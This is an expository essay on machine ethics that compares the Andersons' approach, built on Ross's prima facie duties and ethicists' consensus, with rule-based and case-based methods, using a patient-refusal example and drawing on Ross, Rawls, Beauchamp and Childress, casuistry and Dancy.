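# Prima facie duties and the consensus of ethicists in machine ethics, compared with rule-based and case-based approaches

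## What machine ethics asks, and three ways to answer

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that can work out for themselves which of their possible actions is ethically better. The field draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and took shape around a 2005 symposium of AI researchers. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked in it from the start. They propose to give a machine several moral duties, none of them absolute, and to let it learn from cases on which ethicists already agree which duty prevails in a conflict.

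Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, divide AI ethics into two branches. The much larger one concerns how developers should behave to minimize harm from bad design, careless application or misuse of their systems. The smaller one, machine ethics, concerns how the systems themselves can behave ethically. Anderson and Anderson, in *Machine Ethics* (2011), distinguish the two by who is responsible for ensuring proper behavior. When a machine is a tool, the person using it must make sure it is used properly. Someone steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but a Roomba moves around the room on its own, and supervising its every turn would defeat the purpose of having one.

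A robot vacuum cleaner raises few ethical dilemmas. The Andersons give a better example, a demonstration video of a home robot that could do little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman in its care whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the pills are. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that she knows. The robot also promises to remind her when her favourite programme is on, but it is unclear whether it could cope if keeping a promise conflicted with something more important. In the Andersons' view, even this simple robot has slighted her autonomy and invaded her privacy.

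### Moor's kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical machine" can mean several things, and the field mostly uses the vocabulary of James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. In the weakest sense, it means any machine whose actions have ethical consequences. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor calls these ethical impact agents and mentions the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations in mind, usually safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns the pilot when the plane is too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about its situation, and works out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics, whereas the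 cash machine merely acts according to ethics. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and Moor's prime example is normal adult humans.

Moor thinks machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, since full agents may never exist and implicit ones are too modest a goal. Some object that a machine without consciousness can't really do ethics. Moor answers that a chess program has no consciousness either, yet plays good chess because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The comparison is limited, because the rules of chess settle who won, while people often disagree on ethical questions. Moor recognizes this, so he would rather judge a robot by the justifications it gives than by how often its decisions match human ones.

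In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Susan Anderson thinks the important thing about an explicit agent is that it can defend what it did, in understandable language, by citing the principle from which it calculated its behaviour. She argues that people won't accept a machine as ethical unless it can do this. According to Anderson and Anderson, others in the field reply that a neural network that has learned how to be ethical falls somewhere between the two kinds, and that a machine may not have to be an explicit agent to count as ethical.

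The Andersons want explicit agents that make ethical decisions and act on them but bear no moral responsibility, because they lack the qualities that allow us to hold a human being responsible. In their part of the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, they call this a good feature. They don't want machines that can act unethically, and they want the people who designed and built a machine to take the blame for any unethical behaviour. They also want to keep a human in the loop wherever the ethics is still in dispute. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of systems that researchers have built or specified, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) are not persuaded by such restrictions. They argue that holding a machine back is also a decision with moral weight, and that it gives up whatever good the machine would have done, such as preventing accidents in the case of self-driving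 cars.

### A patient refuses treatment

In the Andersons' standard example, a health worker recommends a treatment and the patient, a competent adult, refuses it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Trying again may mean badgering someone who is entitled to decide about her own body, but accepting may mean abandoning someone who has misunderstood her condition, who is frightened or in pain, or whose relatives have pressured her. A competent patient is generally able to make decisions, but she may still make this one badly informed or under pressure.

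One such patient might refuse a treatment after reading about it and thinking it over for weeks. Another might refuse the same treatment during a bad night because she wrongly believes it will leave her unable to walk. It seems right to accept the first refusal and to go back and talk to the second patient.

A hospital could give its machine a fixed rule to accept every refusal by a competent adult. The machine confirms that the patient is a competent adult who has refused, then deduces the answer. The staff can predict what it will do and check afterwards that it did. The rule gives the right answer for the first patient but the wrong one for the second. The hospital could add an exception for patients who have misunderstood the treatment, then another for patients under pressure from their families, and so on, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a rule with an amendment for every exception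 becomes extremely long. A second hospital might start from a different rule, that staff must never leave a patient to a harm that treatment would prevent, and its machine would deduce the opposite answer just as validly. (Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey a law of this kind, and Moor notes that a robot that applied it thoroughly might interfere with many of our plans, because most plans involve some risk.) Deduction doesn't explain where either rule comes from or why anyone should trust one over the other.

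A case-based machine would search a file of earlier refusals, each stored with the decision people reached at the time, for the one closest to the current patient's. Suppose one man in the file refused the same drug because he had misread the leaflet, and a nurse went back to explain it, which her colleagues agreed was right. His case is a useful precedent for the patient with the false belief about walking. But a program that matched patients on diagnosis, drug and age would also apply it to the woman who had thought about her refusal for weeks, and would send the nurse back to pester her. The two women may be alike in almost everything a hospital record contains except their reasons for refusing. The program can use that difference only if someone has specified, or it has learned, that reasons matter here. Reasons may not matter in every case, since philosophers known as particularists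 hold that whether a feature is morally relevant, and in which direction it counts, depends on the other features of the situation. A case-based approach therefore needs an account of what makes two cases alike.

The Andersons start from several duties that can conflict. The worker should respect the patient's choice, keep her from harm and do her good. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher who drew up a general list of such duties in 1930, called them prima facie duties, meaning that each always counts for or against an act but another can outweigh it. The machine would grade how far each option, accepting the refusal or trying again, satisfies or violates each duty. For the patient who has thought it over, trying again goes against a choice that is fully her own. For the confused patient, it violates the duty to respect her choice less, because her refusal rests on a mistake, and it may spare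 her serious harm. The approach can therefore distinguish the two women without a special exception for either. But the grades don't settle how much harm would justify how much pressure, and Ross offered no principle for resolving such conflicts. Susan Anderson suggests that a machine could learn one by generalising from people's intuitions about the correct answer in particular cases. If that works, the approach takes its evidence from cases and produces something much like a rule.

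### Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics

Moral philosophers have long proposed candidates for the rule the first hospital needed. Two come up often in machine ethics, and each tries to use only one principle.

Utilitarianism judges acts by their results. For act utilitarians, the right act is the available one that will probably produce the greatest balance of good over bad, with everyone affected counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the eighteenth century, proposed calculating this balance by estimating how strong, how long and how likely each person's pleasure or pain would be, then adding up the results. Rule utilitarians apply the test to general rules instead, and tell us to follow the rules that would do the most good overall, even when a particular act under them does not. Faced with the refusing patient, an act utilitarian would estimate the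 chance that she changes her mind, the benefit if she does and the distress of another round of persuasion, and compare the total with that of leaving her alone. Her right to decide has no separate weight. Critics object that the theory can therefore approve of sacrificing one person for a larger gain to others. They also object that only future consequences count, so what people deserve for their past conduct is ignored. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out the practical problems that consequences are hard to foresee and that two reasonable measures of well-being can give different answers.

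Immanuel Kant's ethics is the best-known deontological theory, meaning one that judges acts by whether they conform to duties or rules. Kant tests an act by asking whether you could will that everyone act on its maxim, the personal policy behind it. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did that, no one would believe such promises and the trick would stop working, so the maxim fails. Kant also forbids using people merely as means to an end. Intentions matter more than outcomes in his theory. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a man who tries to deceive a colleague about the shortest way to work but, because he is misinformed, accidentally tells her the truth. For a Kantian, he has still acted wrongly. In the patient's case, the theory plainly rules out tricking her into consent, however much the treatment would help. It gives less guidance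 on whether to raise the subject again honestly, because a policy of accepting refusals and a policy of first checking that the patient has understood both seem to pass the test. The Andersons, like Ross, think an adequate theory must account for both consequences and matters such as rights and justice, so they prefer several duties to one principle.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid systems

People in the field usually sort their systems by a different scheme, which Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach set out in *Artificial morality* (2005). The builders of a top-down system assume that people already have the moral knowledge, and they translate it into a form the machine can apply. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* counts utilitarianism, Kant's principle and Asimov's laws as top-down theories. A bottom-up system learns how to act from correctly labelled examples,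 but it may learn the wrong lesson or fail on cases unlike those examples. A hybrid system combines the two approaches.

Tolmeijer and colleagues applied the scheme to 48 ethical machines. Most came out as top-down, and a little under a quarter as hybrid. Their labels for some of the systems that use duties, cases or a single principle are these:

| System | What it does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller (1994) | compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth | top-down |
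| SIROCCO (2003) | finds past cases and code provisions relevant to a dilemma in engineering | top-down |
| Jeremy (2004) | picks the act with the highest utility, after Bentham | top-down |
| W.D. (2004) | picks the act with the best weighted sum over Ross's duties | hybrid |
| MedEthEx (2006) | advises on dilemmas in medical ethics | hybrid |
| EthEl (2008) | oversees whether patients take their medication | top-down |
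| GenEth (2014) | derives principles from solved dilemmas | hybrid |

Such labels involve some judgement. The team sent a draft to 45 of the systems' authors, and 18 answered. Twelve of those proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor, and the team then revised six entries across four papers.

MedEthEx and GenEth fit the hybrid label well. People supply the general framework of duties, which is the top-down half, and the programs learn how to weigh the duties against each other from experts' answers to particular dilemmas. The survey classifies Truth-Teller and SIROCCO as top-down, which is more surprising because working from past cases sounds like learning from examples. It treats case-based reasoning as a typical top-down technique because people have already decided and encoded the cases, and the program applies them to a new situation.

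EthEl is the odd case in this scheme because it uses the same principle as MedEthEx but is classified differently. When a patient refuses her medication, EthEl applies that principle to decide whether to notify an overseer. The Andersons' learning program extracted the principle for MedEthEx, whereas EthEl received it ready-made, which is presumably why MedEthEx counts as a hybrid and EthEl as top-down. The scheme records how a machine got its ethics but is a poor guide to how the machine reasons afterwards.

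## Ross's prima facie duties and the appeal to considered judgement, 1930 to 1979

In *The Right and the Good*, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) asked whether all right acts share a single feature that makes them right. He thought they didn't, and that the two simplest theories of duty available got ordinary cases wrong.

Kant held that certain duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, must not be broken to relieve someone's distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible, a view Ross called "ideal utilitarianism". Unlike Bentham, they did not think pleasure was the only thing good in itself.

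Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across a serious accident whose victims you could help. Ross thinks you should stop, because relieving distress is, in these circumstances, "more of a duty" than keeping a small promise. Kant's rule, as Ross reads it, requires you to keep the promise. On Moore's theory you should stop because stopping does more good, but Ross rejects that explanation. The two explanations lead to different choices if keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good. Ross would then keep the promise without hesitation, whereas a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either act.

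### The seven duties

Ross's list has seven duties, and each rests on a particular kind of fact about the situation.

| Duty | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | a promise you have made, including an implicit one, such as the understanding that people in conversation won't lie |
| Reparation | a wrong you have done |
| Gratitude | a service someone has done for you |
| Justice | an actual or possible distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people deserve |
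| Beneficence | the fact that you can improve other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure |
| Self-improvement | the fact that you can improve your own virtue or intelligence |
| Non-maleficence | the fact that an act would injure others |

Ross didn't claim that his list of duties was complete, and he shortened it a few pages later. He placed justice and self-improvement under beneficence because bringing about a deserved distribution of happiness and improving your own character are both ways of producing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five remaining basic duties. Ross kept non-maleficence separate from beneficence because he thought it stricter. We wouldn't generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another.

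In Ross's view, many familiar duties combine the basic ones. We should obey the law partly out of gratitude for what our country has given us, partly because living there amounts to an implicit promise to obey, and partly because good laws benefit everyone. Ross thinks lying is wrong because it normally injures the person lied to and because it breaks the understanding that people say what they think. David McNaughton, in a draft of *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, points out that both reasons can be absent. When he plays the card game Cheat with his children, everyone has to lie, and arguably nothing counts against it. A programmer who gave a machine a separate, basic duty not to lie would therefore depart from Ross.

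### Prima facie duty and duty proper

A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that would make the act your duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. Your duty proper is what you ought to do once you have taken everything that matters into account. Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty" because such a duty isn't strictly a duty, and because the Latin, "at first sight", suggests an appearance that may vanish on a closer look. He meant an objective fact about the situation. For example, a promise to a friend is still a promise after you have found a good reason to break it.

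In the accident case, meeting your friend is prima facie right because it keeps a promise, and prima facie wrong because it leaves people in distress whom you could have helped. Helping the victims is prima facie right because it relieves their distress, and prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, which Ross judges to be helping the victims. Afterwards you would feel some compunction about your friend, though not shame, and you would owe it to him to make up for the missed meeting. A rule such as "keep promises except in emergencies" doesn't account for this debt, because the rule would not apply in an emergency.

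Ross also uses the distinction to explain why absolute rules fail. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in a certain way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it, so the law of gravity holds without exception only as a law about tendencies. In the same way, "keep your promises" holds without exception only as a statement about what tends to be right. As a rule about what to do every time, it fails when it conflicts with something more important. Ross says that almost all moralists except Kant agree that it is sometimes right to lie or break a promise. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Absolute rules can also conflict with one another. If promises are absolute, someone who has made two promises and finds she can't keep both will do wrong whatever she does. On Ross's theory, she can still do the right thing by keeping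 the weightier one.

The comparison with physics is limited because Ross has no formula for adding duties like the one physicists use to add forces. This matters to anyone who wants to program the theory.

### A thousand units of good

Ross's best-known argument against ideal utilitarianism also concerns a promise. Suppose keeping your promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, whom you have promised nothing. All other consequences are equal. (Ross didn't believe anyone can measure good this precisely, and used the numbers only to simplify the case.) A utilitarian must say you should break the promise. Ross thinks only a much larger difference would justify breaking it.

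Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises, which is worth, say, x units of good, and breaking one weakens that trust, which does y units of harm. The comparison is then between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise produces more good. Ross answers that we can raise the good that B would get to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as you like. After we subtract y for the damage to trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping it, so the utilitarian must again say that you should break it. Taking trust into account changes how much good would justify breaking a promise, but it still gives the promise no weight of its own. Ross adds a case in which trust plays no part. Two men are dying together, alone, and one has made the other a promise. Ross doesn't believe that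 the duty to keep it would disappear.

W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a critic who sided with the ideal utilitarians, answered with examples of promises that seem to no longer bind once keeping them does no good. In one example, as updated by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne promises to give a poor man $100 in six months, and he wins the lottery before she pays. Most people think she no longer has to pay. Ross replied that she had really promised to pay a poor man, and the man is no longer poor. But a utilitarian can argue that we read the promise this way because that reading is more beneficial.

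Ross's last example is harder for the utilitarian. A dying man entrusts his property to B, who promises to pass it on to C. C knows nothing of the promise, and D could make better use of the property. The utilitarian seems committed to saying that B should give it to D, which Ross called outrageous. Even so, according to the encyclopedia, the case of the 1,001 units is far from decisive, since ideal utilitarians agree with common opinion in so many other cases. A utilitarian can also reply that common opinion about promises is mistaken. Ross's argument works only if ordinary moral convictions count as evidence, so he needs to explain why they should.

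### What we can know, and whose convictions count

Ross thinks we know the prima facie duties for certain. He considers it self-evident, like an axiom of arithmetic, that a promise counts in favour of keeping it, though not obvious to everyone at once. We find that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls do, and by reflecting on these discoveries we see that two and two make four by their nature. Likewise, we first see that keeping one particular promise is prima facie right, then that keeping another is. A mature person who gives the matter enough attention comes to see that the same holds of promises in general, and needs no further proof.

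According to Ross, we never have this certainty about our duty proper. An act usually has some features that count for it and others that count against it, and it will affect people in ways nobody can foresee, so its overall rightness isn't self-evident. We can't deduce it either, because we have no principle for getting from the prima facie duties to a verdict. Ross compares this to judging a poem. We can see that some of its qualities are beautiful and others aren't, but we don't deduce from them how beautiful the whole poem is. The best we can do is reflect on the act as fully as possible, which makes the right choice more likely. Experience of particular cases can teach us with certainty that promises matter, but it doesn't give us a rule for how much they matter.

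Ross's evidence for the theory is what people think about moral questions when they reflect. He writes that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics", as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. A physicist wouldn't rely on what educated people thought about physics before they studied it, because she can check their opinions against observation, but Ross argues that in ethics we have nothing further to check against. He accepts that some convictions are mistaken, just as some perceptions are illusions. But he thinks we should reject a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, and never merely because a theory requires us to.

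This doesn't make professional ethicists authorities, since Ross's thoughtful and well-educated people could just as well be doctors or shopkeepers. He often appeals to "the plain man", whose main moral convictions he regards as knowledge that needs no proof from philosophers. He asks the theorist to compare people's convictions and remove the contradictions between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he isn't entirely consistent about whose convictions these are. Thoughtful, well-educated people may disagree with the plain man, and if Ross is willing to overrule the plain man, he can't so easily fault his rivals for doing the same. An appeal to the consensus of experts is closer to Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who wanted philosophers to systematise and correct common-sense morality. Researchers have since tested whether ethicists judge better than other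 people, but Ross's theory doesn't depend on the answer.

### Is the list just a heap?

In 1931 H. W. B. Joseph objected that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations", as they seemed to be on a view like Ross's. If nothing connects the duties, it is hard to say why these belong on the list and others don't, or how to argue with someone who wants to add one.

Ross had already replied to this complaint in his book. He presented the list as what reflection on our convictions reveals, and would have welcomed a better classification. He noted that Moore's list of things that are good in themselves came from the same kind of reflection. He also saw no reason to assume that every right act is right for the same reason. He was sure that he sometimes ought to do something because he had promised to, and sometimes because he had wronged someone, and he couldn't reduce either reason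 to the other. He preferred "loyalty to the facts" to a hastily reached simplicity.

McNaughton adds that the list has more structure than critics notice. Adding a duty requires showing that it doesn't follow from those already listed, and removing one requires showing that it does, as Ross did with justice. People can therefore give reasons for changing the list, rather than only stating their intuitions. McNaughton says that Euclid's geometry rests on five axioms and nobody calls it unsystematic for having more than one. Robert Audi, another philosopher sympathetic to Ross, suggested in 1993 that the duties might also follow from some deeper theory and still be self-evident, so that we could know each of them in two ways. McNaughton agrees that we could know them in both ways, but he leaves open whether duties that all follow from one source would still be distinct.

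These replies answer the objection that the list is arbitrary. They don't explain why there are these five duties and no others, which Ross was content to leave unexplained.

### No procedure for conflicts

The other common objection, which is more serious for anyone building a machine, is that a theory with several principles needs an account of how to weigh them. The American political philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1971 that without one, such a theory is "but half a conception".

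Ross anticipated this objection too, and first replied that it applies equally to the utilitarians. When they have to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure, they can rely only on an opinion that one is the greater good, which is no better than his own opinion that one duty is more urgent than another. He recognised that this shows only that his rivals are no better off, and he had no procedure of his own to offer. As far as he could see, there are no general rules for comparing how strict the duties are. He said only that keeping promises, repairing wrongs and returning services carry a great deal of weight. For the rest, he quoted Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception", and admitted that this perception is highly fallible.

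McNaughton tries to get more guidance out of the theory. If a promise has weight of its own, it settles the matter whenever the good at stake on the two sides is roughly equal, and only a substantial surplus of good can outweigh it. This much follows without any ranking of the duties. But Ross also writes as if some kinds of duty were weightier than others in general. McNaughton's draft considers a strong reading of this, on which no amount of good could justify breaking a sufficiently solemn promise. He finds that implausible for promises but more plausible for grave harms, such as killing an innocent child. (Elsewhere he has argued that the idea of a generally weightier duty can't be made both coherent and consistent with the rest of Ross's theory.)

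Rawls's own theory of justice avoids the gap by putting its principles in a strict order, with basic rights always ahead of the fair distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ross could object that this order makes a trivial violation of someone's rights wrong even if it brings a massive benefit to the people who are worst off.

McNaughton's account reduces the number of hard cases, but someone still has to judge how large a surplus is enough. A programmer has to find a substitute for the perception that a person can perhaps rely on to make that judgement.

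### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls had looked for a procedure himself twenty years before he made his complaint. His first published article, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), grew out of his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. In it, he asked whether people have a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests, at least in some cases. He began by specifying whose judgements should count as evidence.

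For Rawls, a competent moral judge has at least normal intelligence, knows what an average intelligent person can be expected to know about the world, and knows the facts of the case. She is reasonable, meaning that she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind and tries to allow for her own biases. She can also imagine what each of the conflicting interests means to the people who have it, and weighs each as carefully as if it were her own. Rawls doesn't require any training in ethics. He refuses to define competence by race or class, because he considers doing so a mark of ideology. He also refuses to define it by the principles a judge accepts. He wants to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it, and that would be circular if following it were what made them competent.

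Even a competent judge has bad days, so only some of her judgements count. Rawls calls these considered judgements and sets seven conditions:

1. The judge won't suffer for deciding one way or the other.
2. She has nothing to gain personally from the decision.
3. The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical, and preferably of an ordinary and not especially difficult kind.
4. She has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
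5. She feels certain of her judgement.
6. Competent judges at other times and places have, by and large, decided similar cases in the same way.
7. She hasn't reached the judgement by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The sixth condition makes agreement among competent judges part of the definition of a considered judgement. If a third of the competent judges decide a case one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, none of them has made a considered judgement. The seventh condition guards against another form of circular reasoning, since judgements that people reached by applying a principle can't independently test it. A judge may still use a common-sense rule, such as the rule that people ought to keep their promises.

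The next step is to find principles that fit these judgements. Rawls calls a set of principles an "explication" if any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. It doesn't matter what caused the original judgements. The principles have to make sense in ordinary language to an average competent person, and the fewer the better. The only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find a considered judgement for which it gives no answer or the wrong one.

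A good fit is the first of four reasons for accepting a principle. Competent judges should also come to accept it after open discussion. It should help to settle cases that people still find hard, such as the justification of punishment. And it should sometimes prevail when it conflicts with a considered judgement. Rawls's example is the principle that we shouldn't condemn people morally for characteristics that they couldn't have changed even if they had wanted to. Competent people often break this principle when they blame others, but when someone points out the conflict, they frequently decide that their judgement was wrong.

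Rawls then proposed seven principles of justice and tested some of them on the Inquisition. One is that nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's without good evidence that the two claims would directly and substantially interfere with each other. The inquisitors argued that heretics endangered other people's salvation. They had no evidence for this that met ordinary standards of inductive reasoning, so by Rawls's principle they acted unjustly. He chose a case on which people had already reached a settled judgement, and he didn't expect quick success across all of ethics. He thought philosophers should proceed piece by piece, looking for satisfactory explications of limited areas.

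### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls dropped most of this apparatus. He now defined a considered judgement as one that a person makes when the usual causes of error are absent, for example when she is calm and confident and has no stake in the outcome. You start with your considered judgements and look for principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, you may revise either, and you continue until they agree. Rawls called this agreement reflective equilibrium. Most people are surer that religious intolerance is unjust than they are of any theory, so they would have to reject a principle that allowed it. They are less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so a principle that has worked well in other cases may change their minds.

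The book differs from the 1951 paper partly in degree, since Rawls had already let a principle correct some judgements in the last of the paper's four tests. But in the paper he first collected the judgements and then fitted principles to them, while in the book everything is open to revision. *Defence of Utilitarianism in Early Rawls* traces the change to his 1950s article "Two Concepts of Rules", where he had already moved from a foundationalist approach, in which some beliefs support all the others, towards one in which beliefs support each other by fitting together.

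Agreement between people also matters less in the book. Rawls said that for its purposes only the views of the author and the reader counted, and that other people's opinions served to clear our own heads. O'Neil's defence of Rawls, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, therefore fits the 1951 paper better than the book. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer had accused Rawls of subjectivism, and O'Neil replied that Rawls relies on judgements on which competent judges agree, and that any moral argument must appeal to a consensus at some point. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, criticises the early paper as well, arguing that its design promised more objectivity than Rawls delivered and that the results were more doctrinaire than the method should have allowed.

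### Four principles for medicine

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress applied Ross's idea to medical ethics in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), a textbook for a field in which people with different moral theories must make decisions together. Their approach, principlism, uses four principles: respect for autonomy (letting people make their own informed decisions), nonmaleficence (not harming them), beneficence (doing them good) and justice (distributing benefits, burdens and costs fairly). All four are prima facie in Ross's sense, and none has automatic priority. Unlike Ross's list, theirs makes autonomy a separate principle, which suits a field where patients must consent to what others do to them.

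One of Beauchamp and Childress's two ways of dealing with a conflict between principles is balancing, the method that Ross describes. The doctor accepts that both principles apply and judges which is weightier in this case. In later editions they added conditions that make this judgement less dependent on intuition. For example, anyone who overrides a principle must have a realistic chance of achieving the aim, have no better alternative, and infringe the principle as little as possible.

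Specification, which they also took up in later editions, means adding detail to a principle until it gives guidance. "Respect autonomy" might become "accept a refusal from a competent patient who has understood the treatment and is under no pressure". Under this rule, a doctor may go back to the patient with the false belief about walking, and no longer has to weigh her autonomy against her health. The conflict seems to disappear because someone has already decided how far respect for autonomy should go. Another doctor could specify the principle differently, and the two would have to compare their versions with their considered judgements about other patients. Specification appeals to programmers because it produces rules that a machine can apply, whereas balancing relies more on the doctor's judgement in each case.

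### What a programmer can take from this

The Andersons follow Ross in describing each option by the duties it satisfies or violates. Ross also treats moral convictions as evidence, and Rawls explains how to test a principle against such evidence. A principle that a program learned from ethicists' verdicts on a set of dilemmas would do what Rawls asks of an explication for those cases if competent people who applied it reached the same verdicts. Rawls would also want the principle in a form that an average competent person could understand, which a large table of numerical weights probably isn't.

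The verdicts themselves are harder to justify by these standards. Rawls's paper excludes judgements about hypothetical cases, but the dilemmas written for a program to learn from are often hypothetical. It also excludes judgements reached by consciously applying ethical principles, which ethicists have years of practice in doing. Ross held that even a careful verdict on a particular act is only a probable opinion, so a programmer who treats ethicists' verdicts as the correct answers claims more for them than Ross did.

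The main obstacle is that Ross denied that anyone could give general rules for ranking the duties, while the Andersons set out to learn a procedure for resolving conflicts between them. Rawls also took it as well known that no mechanical method exists for discovering moral principles, and machine learning comes close to being such a method. The disagreement with Ross is smaller than it looks, because he was talking about all duties in all situations and said only that no rules could be given "so far as I can see". A program that advises on one kind of medical dilemma needs a principle for just a few duties in one limited area, which is where Rawls expected success. Ross's warning still applies within that area. If the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature, a principle that fits every case so far may fail on the next patient because of something about her that nobody thought to record.

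## Reasoning from cases: casuistry, case-comparing programs and precedent, 1988 to 2022

Ross had no rule for deciding between conflicting duties. A programmer can look for such a rule, as the Andersons did, or try to settle each hard case by comparing it with cases that people have already settled. Priests and common-law judges reasoned this way long before programmers tried to make computers do it.

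### Casuistry

Casuistry is moral reasoning by analogy with clear, settled cases. It peaked between about 1550 and 1650, when Jesuit priests used it to advise people who came to confession with problems that the commandments didn't plainly cover. Blaise Pascal attacked them in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) for finding excuses for wealthy sinners, and the word "casuistry" has suggested clever dishonesty ever since. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, argued in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) that the method was sound and that Pascal had exposed only its misuse.

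A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that nobody who understands it doubts the answer. For killing, the paradigm might be an unprovoked attack on a harmless stranger. The casuist then orders other cases by how far they depart from it. The victim might have attacked the killer first, been running off with his purse, or only insulted him. The paradigm creates a presumption that the killing was wrong, which holds in each case unless some circumstance defeats it. Self-defence defeats the presumption but an insult doesn't, though some casuists allowed a gentleman to kill over one, and Pascal ridiculed them for it. Conclusions become less certain as the cases get further from the paradigm.

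The method could also change a doctrine without anyone repealing it. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and its paradigm case was a rich man who profits from a poor neighbour's need. As trade grew, casuists asked whether a merchant who helped finance a voyage was doing the same thing. Because the merchant shared the risk of shipwreck and gave up other uses for his money, casuists came to accept his profit while still condemning the man who exploited his neighbour.

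Jonsen and Toulmin expected difficulty where a paradigm fits a case only ambiguously, or where two paradigms fit it and support opposite conclusions. The patient who refuses treatment can raise both problems. The paradigm for accepting a refusal is a competent adult who understands the treatment, has thought about it calmly and says no. The paradigm for talking to the patient again is someone who misheard the doctor. The woman who refuses during a bad night because she wrongly thinks she'll lose the use of her legs resembles the patient who misheard. A woman whose relatives have pressured her is harder to classify. A casuist would ask whether the pressure distorted her choice, as a false belief does, or was the sort of advice families normally give.

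### The commission that agreed on cases

Jonsen and Toulmin's confidence in the method came partly from committee work. In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to recommend rules for research on human subjects, including children, prisoners and fetuses. Jonsen was one of its eleven members, who included scientists, lawyers and theologians, and Toulmin worked for it as a consultant. In a 1981 essay, "The Tyranny of Principles", Toulmin reported that the members usually agreed about particular kinds of case, but that Catholic, Protestant and secular members gave different reasons for their views. He concluded that they were more certain about what was at stake in the cases than about any principle.

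Toulmin and Jonsen were insiders with a thesis to defend, so their account needs some caution. A committee that has to publish recommendations also has a practical motive to agree on them without agreeing on the reasons. The same commission did agree on principles when they were stated broadly enough. Its Belmont Report named respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and Tom Beauchamp helped to draft it while he was writing *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with Childress.

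Toulmin's account of what happened, if correct, suggests that experts with incompatible theories can supply consistent verdicts for training a machine. But a program that generalises from those verdicts may arrive at a principle that none of the experts accepts.

### Dancy's particularism

Casuists and Ross both assume that a morally relevant feature always counts the same way, either for or against an act. For Ross, having promised always counts in favour of doing what you promised, even when something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, denied this in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Suppose I borrow a book from you and then find out that you stole it from the library. Normally, having borrowed a book from you is a reason to return it to you. Ross might say that I still have that reason but the library's claim outweighs it. Dancy thinks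 I have no reason at all to return the book to you. In other cases, a feature that usually counts in favour of an act counts against it. The pleasure an act gives someone is usually a reason to do it, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

Philosophers call this view holism about reasons. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason always counts for or against the same thing, and with the same weight, wherever it occurs. If holism is true, no fixed list of duties can be relied on in every case. For example, a hospital machine might treat a patient's calm as a reason to accept her refusal, because it suggests she has made up her mind. But if a sedative has made her calm, her calm is a reason to come back later.

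A defender of Ross can answer that Dancy has described the features too crudely. The relevant feature might be having borrowed from someone who was entitled to lend, or giving pleasure that isn't pleasure in cruelty. Ross can also let a derived duty, such as the duty not to lie, lapse in a card game while insisting that injury always counts against an act. Dancy expects every refined description to have its own exceptions, and nobody can rule that out by listing examples. But a programmer can leave the matter unsettled for ethics as a whole if she has features that count the same way across one kind of hospital decision, and a way of noticing when they don't.

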